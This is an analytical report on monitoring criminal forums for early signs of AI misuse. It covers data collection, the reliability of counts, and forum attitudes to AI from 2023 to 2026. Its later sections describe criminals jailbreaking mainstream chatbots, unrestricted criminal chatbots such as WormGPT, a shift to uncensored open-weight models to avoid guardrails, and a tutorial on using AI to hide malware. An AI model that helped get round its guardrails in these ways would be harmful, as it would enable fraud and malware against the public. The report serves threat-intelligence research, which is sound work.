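# Underground forums and criminal tutorials as early warning signals for AI misuse

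## What are underground forums, and what would make a post there a warning?

Underground forums are online discussion boards where people openly discuss or trade in crime. Some are on the ordinary web, while others can be reached only through anonymity networks such as Tor. Similar activity takes place in chat channels and illicit marketplaces. Members trade stolen passwords, fraud scripts, malicious software and advice, and since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 they have also discussed, sold and taught the use of AI tools. Security companies, academics, child-protection and counter-extremism groups and AI developers read these forums, hoping to learn how criminals are starting to use AI before many people are harmed. This work is a form of threat intelligence, the collection and analysis of information about attackers, their tools and their plans.

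The hope of getting early warnings from criminal activity online is older than chatbots. In 2015, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, set out to forecast cyberattacks from signals outside the victim's own network. IARPA's *Cyber-Attack Automated Unconventional Sensor Environment (CAUSE) Proposers’ Day* (2015) gave analysis of black-market sales as an example of what teams might try. In Federal News Network's *Forecasting cyber attacks not a rainy day goal for Intel community*, IARPA's Jason Matheny pointed to attackers' chatter and the black-market prices of zero-day exploits, which are attacks on software flaws that the maker does not yet know about.

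### The places and the people in them

Forums differ most in how hard they are to join. HackForums, on the ordinary web, draws beginners. Exploit, XSS and RAMP require an invitation or strict vetting, and *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) classes them as elite communities. A forum's section labels are a poorer guide to skill than its entry requirements. *A “sophisticated attack”?* (Collier and Clayton, 2022) reports that "beginner hacking" sections are often about romance scams and get-rich-quick schemes, and that most threads in "advanced hacking" sections also show no real technical knowledge, with members swapping automation scripts, patterns for frauds and lessons in using tools.

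Tor makes a site's server hard for police to locate, but it also makes the site harder for customers to reach. Even a small inconvenience drives away some customers, and Collier and Clayton note that far more cybercrime and drug-buying services operate on the ordinary web than on Tor. Much of the traffic now runs through chat services. Sellers use Telegram channels to advertise and to help customers, while Discord hosts private, invitation-only groups. Marketplaces are closer to ordinary online shops, with listings and seller ratings. In November 2025 Flare Systems, the threat intelligence company that supplied the data for Dupont and colleagues, was collecting about 150,000 posts a day from 170 forums and 29 marketplaces, along with more than 240 million messages from over 87,000 Telegram channels.

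Criminals who are strangers have little reason to trust one another, yet they have built a specialised industry. *The Cybercrime Industry* (Lusthaus, 2025) treats this as a paradox. Forums help make the trade possible. Many operators provide reputation scores and an escrow service, in which a third party holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive. These features also leave a record of who sold what and whether the buyer was satisfied, which helps outsiders judge a post.

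The industry took decades to form. According to *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), small numbers of skilled enthusiasts in the 1980s and early 1990s built their own tools and broke into networks themselves. Later arrivals started out with tools that others had made. These tools were awkward to use, so some people began selling help with setting them up, and toolmakers eventually found that they earned more by selling a running service than by selling software. The result is cybercrime-as-a-service, in which specialists rent or sell one part of a crime to other criminals. One group breaks into company networks and sells the access. Another rents out a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. In ransomware, where criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, the service provider supplies the malicious software, a dashboard and storage for stolen files.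 The customer only has to deliver the software, set the ransom, collect the money and launder it.

Collier and Clayton call these customers entrepreneurs and hold them responsible for the vast majority of direct, serious harm. Few of them know much about technology. The beginners below them can just about use a service or follow a how-to guide. Running the services involves a lot of dull upkeep, and *Crime is boring* links the tedium to burnout and to providers withdrawing them.

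### Why adoption matters more than invention

Criminals seldom invent the techniques they use; they repackage existing ones. Collier and Clayton argue that new types of attack almost always come from academics and security professionals, who publish them, or from states, which do not. The teenagers who breached the British internet provider TalkTalk in 2015 used a method that had existed since before they were born. Phishing kits, the ready-made web pages that trick people into typing in their passwords, had barely changed in fifteen years when Collier and Clayton wrote.

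Hughes and colleagues attribute the pattern to the underground's lack of research money, research skills and the organisation to develop new science. Its members do innovate in business models and crime scripts (the step-by-step routines for committing a type of crime), and they are good at adapting mature, legitimate products for crime. Likewise, essentially nobody in the underground can build a frontier language model, so criminals have to use models from technology companies or open research communities.

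Monitoring forums is therefore a poor way to spot a new technique being invented, but a much better way to spot ordinary offenders adopting one. The time between invention and adoption varies enormously. Rowhammer is an attack on computer memory that researchers have studied for years but criminals have never used at any scale. Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that was trivial to exploit, was disclosed in 2021, and mass attacks followed within hours.

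### Two accounts of how a new method spreads

In the early 1960s, the sociologist Everett Rogers began developing the best-known account of how innovations spread, which Dupont and colleagues apply to cybercrime. In this account, a person who meets an innovation goes through five stages. They learn that it exists and how it works (knowledge), form an opinion of it, often with peers (persuasion), adopt or reject it, usually after a trial (decision), use it (implementation), and check whether the benefits were real, then either adapt it or give it up (confirmation). Five perceived qualities affect how fast people adopt an innovation: whether it has a clear advantage over what they already have, whether it fits their needs and values, how easy it is to understand, whether they can try it out, and whether others can see the results.

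Rogers divided a population by when people adopt something new. Innovators are the first 2.5%, early adopters the next 13.5%, the early majority 34%, the late majority another 34%, and laggards the last 16%. These percentages are only a rough guide. Early adopters matter most to someone watching a forum because they are the respected members whose endorsement the early majority waits for.

A forum shows the persuasion in this process far better than the trials and actual use. Members argue openly in threads about whether a tool is any good, but they try it and use it on their own computers, and a criminal with a profitable method has good reason to keep it from rivals and the police. Nobody knows how many offenders there are, so a watcher cannot say precisely how far along Rogers's curve a method has moved.

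The second account starts from the business and not from the person. Anderson, Clayton and colleagues (2021), in *Silicon den*, treat cybercriminals as the founders of small technology firms and examine what lets a crime start, grow and level off. Hughes and colleagues set the scheme out as six stages, which ransomware can illustrate:

1. Preconditions make the crime possible at all. Ransomware at its present scale needed a way for strangers to pay across borders, which cryptocurrency provided.
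2. Barriers to entry, such as skill or scarce resources, keep most people out. Few criminals could write the malicious software themselves.
3. Pathways to scale let a working crime grow. Developers began renting their software to others.
4. Bottlenecks hold growth back. Many victims could not work out how to pay in Bitcoin, and gangs set up customer service operations to help them.
5. Defenders are absent or frustrated. Some states tolerate criminal groups that attack only foreigners.
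6. Saturation sets the limit, as criminals compete for the same machines, customers and victims.

Anderson and colleagues say the framework may help predict which new crimes will succeed. It draws attention to posts showing that a barrier or bottleneck has gone, which Rogers's scheme would not single out. For example, a thousand enthusiastic comments about voice cloning may matter less than one reliable service that handles the part buyers could not manage.

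Most new ideas in cybercrime come to nothing, partly because cybercriminals cannot raise investment and have to pay for experiments out of their takings. A post on the Cambridge security blog Light Blue Touchpaper compares this to running a technology start-up with the finances of an ice-cream stall. Hughes and colleagues also cite predatory competitors, police pressure and legitimate jobs that attract skilled people. Many experiments fail before they grow, and those that survive take a long time to mature. The central difficulty in treating forum posts as warnings is that most of what members get excited about will never hurt many people.

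### What makes a signal a warning

In this report, an early warning is a signal that appears before the harm, is more common when harm is coming than when it is not, and leaves time to act. A post can meet some of these conditions but not others. A boast about a completed fraud comes too late, and a prediction that AI will change everything is equally likely whether or not harm is coming.

Lead time is the time between a signal's appearance and the harm. Forecasters often measure to the first report of an event instead, so published figures need careful reading. IARPA used "lead time" for the time from the warning to the report and "utility time" for the time from the warning to the event itself. In its worked example, an attack takes place on 4 August and the victim reports it on 10 August. A warning issued on 1 August has nine days of lead time and three of utility time. A warning issued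 on 6 August has four days of lead time, even though it comes two days after the attack.

Muthiah, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *EMBERS at 4 years*, also measured lead time from the warning to the news report. Their system forecast protests in Latin America from news, social media and other public data. After three years, its warnings came an average of 9.76 days before the news, against a target of seven. Lead time was the easiest target to meet because people who plan a protest call for it publicly, sometimes weeks ahead. Criminals have no reason to announce a victim and a date, but they do have to look for customers in public, or nearly so.

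As an invented example, suppose forum members discuss 1,000 new criminal uses of AI in a year, and 20 of them go on to cause serious harm. The base rate, which is the share of all uses that cause serious harm, with or without a tutorial, is 2%. A watcher issues one warning for each use that gets a tutorial. Tutorials appear for 16 of the 20 harmful uses and 98 of the other 980, so the watcher issues 114 warnings. Precision is the share of warnings that prove right, which is 16 out of 114, or 14%. Recall is the share of harmful uses that the watcher warned of, which is 16 out of 20, or 80%.

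The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the signal itself. Tutorials appear for 80% of the harmful uses and 10% of the harmless ones, so they are eight times as common when harm is coming, and the ratio is 8. Multiplying the odds of harm before the signal by this ratio gives the odds after it. The odds were 20 to 980, or 1 to 49, before the signal and are 8 to 49 after it, which is again a 14% chance. Harm is still unlikely because it was so rare before the signal. The table adds two other signals for comparison.

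| Signal (invented figures) | Harmful uses showing it, of 20 | Harmless uses showing it, of 980 | Precision | Recall | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any discussion | 20 | 980 | 2% | 100% | 1 |
| A tutorial | 16 | 98 | 14% | 80% | 8 |
| Repeat sales | 10 | 10 | 50% | 50% | 49 |

People who ignore the base rate expect far too much of a signal that looks reliable. Axelsson (1999) applied this to alarms on computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. If an alarm catches two intrusions a day and also goes off falsely 100 times, about 2% of its alarms are real, and Axelsson expected the person on duty to stop responding to any of them.

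A stricter rule for issuing warnings usually raises precision and lowers recall. The protest forecasters had a recall of 0.80 and a precision of 0.59 after one year; a year later, recall had fallen to 0.65 and precision had risen to 0.94. Which is better depends on the user. Some of the forecasters' analysts wanted every possible event and filtered the alerts themselves, while others wanted a few alerts they could rely on. An AI company can tolerate many false alarms when deciding which threads to read, but not when deciding whether to withdraw a product.

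### Four kinds of post

The likelihood ratio measures what intelligence analysts call diagnostic value. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) calls evidence "diagnostic" when it changes the relative likelihood of the competing explanations. Its chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* gives the example of a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness. Another example is whether Iraq would retaliate for an American bombing in 1993. Saddam Hussein's public statements had no diagnostic value, since he might have said the same thing either way. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents would have had some, because they were more likely if Iraq was preparing an operation.

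Forum posts also range from statement to preparation, and they can be divided into four kinds. Talk is the weakest signal because it takes no effort, and members who want to look competent will talk about any new technology. In Rogers's terms, it is evidence of knowledge and persuasion, and perhaps of nothing further.

An advertisement is somewhat stronger evidence, because the seller has put in some effort and expects demand, but it is still a sales claim. Collier and Clayton describe toolmakers who present trivial changes as a new method of attack, hold flash sales and decorate their software with skulls. An advertisement for a criminal AI chatbot shows that somebody thinks the idea will sell, but not that the product works or even exists.

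A tutorial breaks a method into steps that others can follow. Collier and Clayton count how-to guides among the things that have made once-difficult crimes possible for beginners, and they observe that criminal entrepreneurs tend to move into a type of crime once it requires less skill. A good tutorial is therefore a sign that a barrier to entry is falling. Some tutorials are filler or exist to sell a paid course, so the content matters more than the title.

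Repeat sales and credible reports of successful use are the strongest evidence. A customer who comes back has reached Rogers's confirmation stage and found the method worth paying for again. Sellers can fake reviews, but a long run of completed escrow payments to established members is expensive to fake. This evidence comes later than talk, which may appear years before any harm. By the time buyers return, there are probably already victims, and a warning can only be about how much further the crime will spread.

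## How are posts collected and counted, and how far can the counts be trusted?

To find out whether posts about AI are becoming more common, researchers must get into the forums, copy them, pick out the relevant threads (conversations under one title) and work out what they are about. Each step loses material or introduces errors. Two academic teams, at Cambridge and Montreal, have published enough detail for outsiders to follow their work from start to finish. Security firms publish far larger counts but explain far less about how they produced them.

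### Getting in

Most academic research has relied on forums that anyone can join. The main archive for this research is CrimeBB, which the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre builds by scraping (using a program to copy forum pages automatically). When the paper *CrimeBB* introduced the archive, it held more than 48 million posts from four forums. Wilson and colleagues later reported more than 99 million posts from 34 forums in five languages. Pankow, Hutchings and Clayton (2025) found 131 publications that used the Centre's data, so any gap in its coverage carries over into many studies.

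Invitation-only forums are much harder to copy. For *Crime VIP*, Mischinger, Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil (2026) scraped one using a single account from an industry partner who wished to stay anonymous. A ban could have ended the project, and racing through ten-year-old posts might have looked suspicious, so their program imitated the pace of a human reader. It took them from July 2020 to August 2025 to collect 1.3 million posts, and the account could not open the forum's restricted sections. About 72% of the posts were in Russian and 14% in English. Mischinger and colleagues argue that relying on open, mostly English-speaking forums has biased earlier research, since serious criminals tend to gather in closed ones.

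Commercial firms collect far more data than universities. Flare, which supplied the Montreal team's data, collects more each day than even the richest universities could handle, according to Dupont and colleagues. Flare's forum archive goes back to 2017.

The law also limits what analysts can see. The Department of Justice's *Legal Considerations when Gathering Online Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2020) explains the risks under US federal criminal law. Analysts who only read what members post openly run practically no risk of prosecution. They may use an invented identity, but impersonating a real person without permission or getting in with a stolen password can cause legal trouble. Asking questions is riskier, because investigators cannot easily tell an analyst from a criminal planning a crime. Some forums require newcomers to prove themselves by buying or handing over malicious software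 or stolen personal data. Analysts who comply may be breaking the law, so those who stay within it see least of the forums with the strictest entry tests.

The guidance on purchases deals with companies buying malicious software, information about software flaws, or stolen data that they own or whose owner has consented. A researcher who bought a stolen chatbot account to see whether it worked would not fit these cases unless the account's owner had consented. The guidance does not cover forums that trade in child sexual abuse material, where intentional access is itself a crime.

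To limit legal risk, Mischinger and colleagues saved only text and replaced everything else with markers. More than 40,000 posts had images, and almost 2,000 had embedded frames, usually for video. A tutorial that depends on screenshots or a recording is partly missing from an archive like this.

### The Cambridge study: from 808,526 threads to 3,203

Hughes and colleagues searched CrimeBB for 13 terms, including "GPT", "Claude", "LLM", "prompt" and "model". They made the search deliberately broad. If a term appeared in the name of a board (a forum section), they took every thread on that board, and if it appeared in even one post, they took the whole thread. This gave 808,526 threads up to 10 December 2025.

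They then dropped every thread that began before November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, which removed 88% of the matches and left 97,895. Some of the dropped threads must have been about earlier kinds of AI, but others probably matched because "model" and "prompt" are common words in discussions of phones and computers. The date filter also removes recent AI talk in long-running threads, though Hughes and colleagues assumed that forum rules push new subjects into new threads. The search terms are all in English, so a Russian thread about "neural networks" would be missing unless somebody in it also typed a name such as GPT.

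Nobody could read 97,895 threads closely, so the team drew three samples:

- 300 threads at random, spread across forums and dates
- 300 threads spread across topics, which a statistical model had identified
- all 2,603 threads that a language model had labelled as relevant to AI-assisted coding or hacking

Together these make 3,203 threads, which two researchers read and sorted into themes by hand. One of them also read more than 20,000 other discussions and spent about five hours browsing the scraped sites. The language model supplied 81% of the main sample, so its errors matter a lot.

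### The Montreal study: from 12,707 threads to 163

Dupont and colleagues searched Flare's tool with a question, "How are AI and its malicious uses discussed?", rather than a list of keywords. A language model returned 12,707 threads from January to July 2025. A second tool condensed each long thread into about half a dozen sentences, and a third translated posts from Russian, Chinese and other languages. The researchers read the summaries and kept 163 threads, or 1.3%, which contained 2,264 messages from 1,661 contributors on 21 forums. They then analysed this material by hand.

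They attribute the drop to three exclusion rules. They left out threads about making pornography or non-consensual intimate images, which came mostly from low-level forums and seemed peripheral to their question. They left out schemes for automated cryptocurrency trading, which looked more like scams aimed at other criminals than real innovation. They also left out long lists of free AI tools, some with as many as 500 entries, because the lists included no discussion of whether any tool was useful for crime.

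Those choices are reasonable for a study of how an innovation spreads among hackers, but they mean the count of 163 can't be used to measure how much criminals talk about AI. The first rule alone excludes one of the best-documented harms.

### How often the software gets it wrong

Hughes and colleagues used a topic model to track subjects over time. The model turns each thread into a list of numbers, giving similar numbers to threads with similar meanings, and then groups threads whose numbers are close. A group needed at least ten threads to count as a topic, and threads that didn't fit any topic went into a leftover category. The model produced 122 topics, and the researchers identified 11 as being about AI.

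Hughes and colleagues tested the model on six boards devoted to AI, all on one site, and it put 43.7% of the threads in the leftover pile. These errors are probably most common on the newest subjects, which matter most for early warning, because a new subject starts with too few threads to form a topic. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that new AI discussions may end up among the leftovers for this reason.

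The team labelled threads with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, which they ran on their own machines for four days so that the data never left their control. The model classified each thread by whether it was about "vibe coding" (describing a program in ordinary language and letting AI write it) or its hacking equivalent. If it was, the model also labelled whether members were using the method, discussing it, changing how they worked or getting past an obstacle.

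The researchers' rough impression was that about 80% of the threads the classifier marked as relevant really were, which is an estimate of its precision. They give no figure for recall, so nobody knows how many of the 95,292 threads it rejected were relevant. The classifier almost always chose the wrong category. The researchers had checked a trial run of 100 threads and found the results acceptable, but fewer than five of those threads had received either of the two rarest labels, so the trial did not reveal the problem.

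The model's selection was also misleading. The threads it picked were longer, more detailed and more obviously about AI than those in the other samples, and a researcher who read only these would have concluded that AI-assisted coding dominated the discussion. The random and topic-based samples contained far more common uses that the model's selection missed entirely, because the model had picked threads that fit its prompt. When the team extended the study to 10 July 2026, 548 of the 575 threads they read came from the same kind of labelling, so the later results depend on it even more.

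Flare's tools have a much better published record. In *The Use of Large Language Models (LLM) for Cyber Threat Intelligence (CTI)*, Clairoux-Trépanier, Beauchamp and colleagues (2024) used a system built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise about 700 daily conversations from XSS, Exploit and RAMP and answer set questions about them, such as whether anyone was selling something. Two people checked the answers. Average accuracy was 96.23%, precision 90% and recall 88.2%. Three of the paper's six authors worked at Flare.

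The test measured how well the system described a conversation it had already received. Dupont and colleagues cite these results as reassurance about their own search, but the test didn't measure how well the system could find the right conversations among billions, and none of the questions was about AI. The system also can't be compared fairly with the Cambridge labeller, because their tasks differ too much. Members usually state in the post whether they are selling something, while judging whether AI has changed how they work takes interpretation.

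The system did worse on some questions than its averages suggest. It missed about a third of the conversations in which critical infrastructure was a target. When it reported that criminals were actively exploiting a software flaw, it was right 75% of the time. Even that figure overstates its reliability, because Clairoux-Trépanier and colleagues had added extra conversations so that every question had enough positive cases to test. About 7% of the test conversations involved active exploitation. If the true share were 1%, the same error rates would mean that only about 28% of such reports were right.

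Two of the recurring errors directly affect the counts. The system coded news stories as live sales. When a member posted about a police officer's arrest for selling fake certificates, for example, it recorded a certificate for sale. It also processed each day of a thread separately, so when one seller spread updates about a database over many days, it found nothing of interest in one day's post. Clairoux-Trépanier and colleagues point out that splitting threads can just as easily make one sale look like several.

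### Why one count is under 100 and another is over 22 million

The 11 AI topics in the Cambridge data never had more than 100 threads a month. The threat intelligence firm Flashpoint, in its *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), counted over 22 million posts "discussing or advertising AI for criminal-related activities" in the first half of 2026. Flashpoint's *Navigating AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026) described the 22 million as posts about AI "toolkits for criminal deployment", and a news report by Gibson, *AI-driven cybercrime moves into operational mainstream* (2026), described them as "illicit discussions involving criminal AI toolkits". One discussion can contain many posts, and a post that mentions AI need not be about a toolkit.

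Counting posts instead of threads explains only a little of the gap. The closed forum that Mischinger and colleagues copied had 6.5 posts per thread on average, and the Montreal threads had about 14. The breadth of the search matters more. The 97,895 Cambridge threads that matched a keyword average about 2,600 a month, so searching by keyword instead of topic raises the count at least 26-fold within a single archive. The topic model's errors are too small to explain that difference. If it misses 43.7% of AI threads everywhere, the true monthly maximum would be about 180 instead of 100.

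Most of the difference comes from repeated advertisements on Telegram. Flashpoint counted 17.4 million posts for October 2026, and its *AI Threat Report* (2026) attributes 13.6 million posts advertising AI services that month to Telegram. Signal came next with about 27,000, and GitHub Gist, Reddit and Pastebin, none of them a crime forum, had between 5,000 and 21,000 each. Flashpoint says that sellers often repeat an advertisement across many channels and that its figures do not represent separate products or people.

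Repetition can inflate post counts. A hypothetical seller who might have one thread on a forum could use software to post the same advertisement to 200 channels every hour, which would produce 144,000 posts in 30 days. About 95 such sellers would account for all 13.6 million posts.

| Source | Unit | Period | Monthly figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dupont and colleagues | Threads kept after review by hand | January–July 2025 | about 23 on average |
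| Hughes and colleagues | Threads in 11 AI topics | November 2022–December 2025 | never over 100 |
| Hughes and colleagues | Threads matching a keyword | November 2022–December 2025 | about 2,600 on average |
| Flashpoint | Posts discussing or advertising AI for crime | January–June 2026 | about 3.7 million on average |
| Flashpoint | Posts discussing AI and illicit activity | October 2026 | 17.4 million |

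Flashpoint does not disclose enough to let readers convert one of these units into another. It says it used natural language processing to produce the midyear figure, but it does not publish the queries, the error rate or the number of distinct sellers. It acknowledges that its queries change as the threat changes, which makes even its own figures hard to compare over time.

Flashpoint's earlier numbers are a reason for caution. Enterprise Security Tech reported a Flashpoint count of 2.5 million AI-related posts for January to May 2025, or about 500,000 a month. Flashpoint (2026) later reported a rise from 362,000 mentions in November 2025 to more than 6 million in December, and interpreted it as a rapid move from experiments to working criminal systems. Criminals may have become more active that month, but a new query or a few automated advertising campaigns could also produce a sixteenfold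 rise. The monthly average for the following half-year was well below the December figure. Help Net Security's *Agentic attack chains advance as infostealers flood criminal markets* gives Flashpoint's total for 2025 as over 1.5 billion discussions. Twelve months at the December peak would total only about 72 million, so the annual and monthly figures cannot be counts of the same thing.

Percentages avoid the question of units, but they don't show how large the counts were or whether the sources changed. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the security firm KELA found a 200% increase in mentions of malicious AI tools during 2024. A 200% increase could be a rise from 50 mentions to 150 or from 50,000 to 150,000. A firm that adds sources during the year will also find more mentions of any topic.

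### Who is really posting

Even a perfect count of posts would not reliably measure what criminals think, because some posters are not criminals. Police and security firms have people inside most of the larger forums, who have to post regularly to keep up a believable identity. Dupont and colleagues warn that an unknown number of the messages they analysed may come from undercover analysts. Analysts who want to stay within the law are more likely to ask general questions than to offer stolen goods, so their posts are probably most common among requests for information about new tools.

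Members also post about what they read in the press. In January 2025, a member of XSS wrote that a criminal chatbot called GhostGPT was all over the news and asked whether it even existed. Another was looking for a "darkGPT" after hearing about it elsewhere, and got the reply that it sounded like marketing aimed at beginners. Each of these posts counts as a mention of a criminal AI service. A security firm's report can therefore lead to news stories that prompt forum members to ask questions, which raise the count in the firm's next report.

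Software can also write posts. The Cambridge data include threads about using AI-generated text for spam and about how to detect it. Nobody has a good estimate of how much forum or Telegram content is now machine-written. A watcher can easily remove exact copies of an advertisement from a count, but this becomes much harder when the seller has a language model reword every copy.

Counts can also be too low because criminals keep profitable methods quiet. In addition, Flashpoint's midyear report describes criminals moving to AI models that run on their own machines, where they have less need to ask for help in public. If that is right, forum discussion could fall while use rises.

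### Firms with something to sell

Firms that publish these counts usually sell protection against the threat they are counting, which Hughes and colleagues say gives them a clear incentive to present small experiments as a major trend. The firms' observations may still be accurate, but the incentive affects which numbers they put in a headline.

Counts from university research can also be unreliable. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, an April 2025 working paper from MIT's Sloan School of Management, stated that "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks" (Siegel, Zeijlemaker et al., 2025). Two of the four authors worked at Safe Security, a company that sells cyber-risk products. The researchers linked 2,272 of the 2,811 ransomware attacks in their records for 2023 and 2024, or 80.83%, to groups that they classed as users of AI.

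The attacks they list for eight named groups add up to exactly 2,272. They labelled these groups "AI-enabled" and counted all their attacks, without showing that AI played a part in any particular one. The result therefore depends entirely on the labels. If LockBit, which had 815 attacks, were not labelled AI-enabled, the share would fall to 52%.

The security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who monitors many of the groups, said that the labels were wrong and that the paper offered no evidence for them. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) reported that MIT Sloan took the paper down after the criticism. Siegel replied that the paper's main points were that AI use in ransomware was increasing and that someone should find a way to measure it. By then several outlets had repeated the figure.

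### What researchers can publish

Forum members have not agreed to take part in research, and asking them would be impractical. Hughes and colleagues rely on British Society of Criminology guidelines, which allow researchers to study publicly accessible communities without consent when they report on collective behaviour. That argument is harder to make for invitation-only forums.

Quoting posts is also a problem, because anyone can paste a quoted sentence into a search engine and find the person who wrote it. The Cambridge team altered every quotation and did not name the forums. Dupont and colleagues named forums and dated the posts, but had a language model replace each username with a similar one. Altering quotations protects people who may have done nothing illegal, but it makes it harder for readers to check the context. Academics can partly solve this by licensing CrimeBB and repeating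 the search. Security firms generally keep their data private, so outsiders cannot check a figure like 22 million in the same way.

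## What have forum users said and done about AI since ChatGPT appeared?

Three teams have read forum threads to learn what criminals think of AI, which post counts don't show. Hughes and colleagues at Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde covered open forums from November 2022 to July 2026. Dupont and colleagues read threads from the first half of 2025, including some from elite forums. The security company Sophos reviewed forum discussions in November 2023, early 2025 and June 2026. All three found plenty of curiosity, a lot of disappointment and some steady use of AI for dull work. In January 2026, forum members began using Claude, Anthropic's model, for everyday programming on a large scale.

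### Excitement and disappointment, 2023 and 2024

In 2023 many forum members hailed ChatGPT as a great leap forward. Early discussion extended beyond hacking, as the many members who earn money by pushing web pages up Google's rankings started a burst of threads about whether chatbots would replace search engines.

Criminal AI services appeared within months of ChatGPT's release. WormGPT, the best known, went on sale in June 2023 as a chatbot without guardrails. Hughes and colleagues found many requests for free access to such services but very little discussion of whether they were useful. Members posted chats in which a bot discussed illegal subjects, usually in very general terms. Press coverage made WormGPT seem more prominent on the forums than it was, since fewer than 25 threads discussed it at any one time.

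Sophos' *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs* (November 2023) examined four forums. On two of them, it found fewer than 100 posts about AI, compared with almost 1,000 about cryptocurrencies over a similar period. Skilled members on the elite forums Exploit and XSS discussed what AI might do one day but rarely tried to write malicious software with it. Less skilled members on Breach Forums and Hackforums shared programs that AI had written for them, none of which looked new or sophisticated. XSS's administrator set up a chatbot, built on ChatGPT, to answer members' technical questions, but it refused to tell one member how to write malicious software.

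WormGPT closed in August 2023. Its developers blamed media attention and admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT", which anyone could match with a well-known jailbreak. Some customers said WormGPT had been a scam.

Talk of criminal AI services in the Cambridge archive declined from early 2024. Sophos listed ten such services and similar tools in its first review. A year later, its follow-up, *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)*, reported only three new ones. One had a broken download link and another was unfinished. The third was a publicly available tool for security testing, which a forum member dismissed as no different from normal ChatGPT. On one prominent Russian-language forum, members wrote fewer than 150 posts about language models in a year, while the section for buying and selling access to company networks gained more than 600 threads.

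The second review did find a small shift. A handful of criminals had added AI to tools for spam, bulk email and searching large data sets. More ambitious plans had not been carried out. One member announced the world's first autonomous AI system for controlling hijacked computers, then admitted that it was "a product of my imagination for now".

### Jailbreaks, coding assistants and lost work, late 2024 to 2025

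Members who lost interest in criminal services tried to jailbreak mainstream models. This was fairly easy at first, but Hughes and colleagues describe widespread frustration from late 2024. Working jailbreaks became hard to find, and most lasted only a few days or a week. Members then turned to open-weight models, which they could run on their own computers, where developers could not block jailbreaks with updates. These models were slower and much less capable, and they needed expensive hardware. The security company ReliaQuest found whole threads ranking uncensored models and quotes a member who complained that GPT models became more censored with each update.

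Hughes and colleagues take these complaints as compelling evidence that guardrails work. A determined person can still get around them, but the extra effort and cost make it hard to build a large business on a jailbreak. However, AI companies can read open forums too, so a member with a reliable jailbreak has a good reason not to post it. The complaints therefore show that beginners were struggling, but they are weaker evidence about anyone else.

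In 2025, forum users discussed coding assistants more. Those who could already program found them useful, mostly in their day jobs and hobbies. One had spent an hour trying ten scripts for sorting email before ChatGPT wrote one that worked the first time. Beginners did worse because they could not tell which part of the code was broken. When a member posted a lesson on using AI to hide malicious software from antivirus programs, another replied that a threat analyst dealing with the results could finish a day's work in an hour.

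Other members worried that relying on AI would ruin their skills. From mid-2025 they also worried about their income, and the number of threads about AI and employment rose sharply. A freelance web developer complained that everyone with a coding assistant was now advertising as an experienced professional. Sophos reported the same fear among people who write malware for others in its June 2026 review, *AI in the underground*.

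### The Montreal team's 163 threads

Dupont and colleagues give the most detailed picture of the first half of 2025. They labelled each thread's content with codes, such as "jailbreaking" or "skepticism", and grouped the codes into six themes. A thread could receive several codes, so the percentages are best understood as shares of all codes, not of threads.

| Theme | Share | Most common code within it |
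|---|---|---|
| Misuse of legal AI products | 24.4% | Jailbreaking (12.8%) |
| Market for criminal AI tools | 22.8% | Commercial criminal products (16.4%) |
| Concerns about AI | 17.6% | Scepticism (8.8%) |
| Criminal innovation | 15.2% | The theme has only one code |
| Curiosity | 12.0% | Curiosity about criminal uses (8.8%) |
| Learning | 8.0% | Tutorials (5.6%) |

Forum members discussed legal AI products in 61 threads, mentioning ChatGPT in 32 of them, DeepSeek in 17, Claude in 12, Grok in 11, and Gemini and Llama in six each. They liked DeepSeek and other models they could run themselves because these had fewer restrictions and kept their questions private. They found Claude harder to jailbreak. Members discussed criminal products in 50 threads and often suspected that these products were jailbroken versions of ordinary models.

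The team also rated the technical expertise in each thread. In 39.9% of threads, nobody showed more knowledge than an ordinary chatbot user. Another 28.2% had participants who understood the strengths and faults of particular AI features, and 31.9% had participants who seemed able to design and build AI systems. The ratings are subjective, and one expert can raise the rating of a thread full of beginners. Still, the large share of threads in the top category suggests that forum scepticism does not come only from people who cannot use the tools.

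Members doubted both the quality of AI tools and the safety of using them. They agreed that OpenAI and Anthropic cooperate with the police. One XSS member advised the others to treat every new chat as if an investigator had summoned them to the station. Members also suspected that criminal AI services might be police traps or might secretly send stolen data to the developer. Some scepticism may have been self-interested. A Dread member who argued that good malicious software still takes human skill added, "I am probably trying to protect my job out here".

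A smaller, more inventive group discussed using AI to rehearse a deception before trying it on a company, to tell scam callers what to say during a conversation, or to negotiate with ransomware victims. In March 2025, members of the Exploit forum asked for a section on AI. One warned, "We are lagging behind, comrades", and the administrators created the section.

Dupont and colleagues concluded that criminal use of AI was still at the stage of experiment and curiosity, with a small core of innovators in Rogers's sense. They cite how few relevant conversations they found among 692,333 posts. The sceptical tone of the threads supports their conclusion better than that comparison, which exaggerates how rare the subject was because their exclusion rules had already removed many threads about AI.

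### Claude becomes ordinary, January to July 2026

The data in the first version of the Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde study ended in December 2025, and its findings made news the following spring. The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* summarised them, and Desmarais (2026) reported for Euronews in May that hackers had had little success with AI, but the forums had changed by then.

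Hughes and colleagues added threads up to 10 July 2026 and found that members had begun using Claude in large numbers from January, as programmers in legitimate companies were doing. Members used it overwhelmingly for the generic code that any online business needs, and seldom for code specific to crime. Newcomers still complained that they could not get anything useful out of it. Complaints about "technical debt", the repair work that builds up from carelessly written software, became much more common.

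The number of matching threads also rose about fourfold, from about 2,600 a month in the original search to about 11,000 a month in the extension, which added 77,395 threads in seven months. Hughes and colleagues do not comment on this rise. Some of it may reflect forums added to the archive rather than greater interest in AI.

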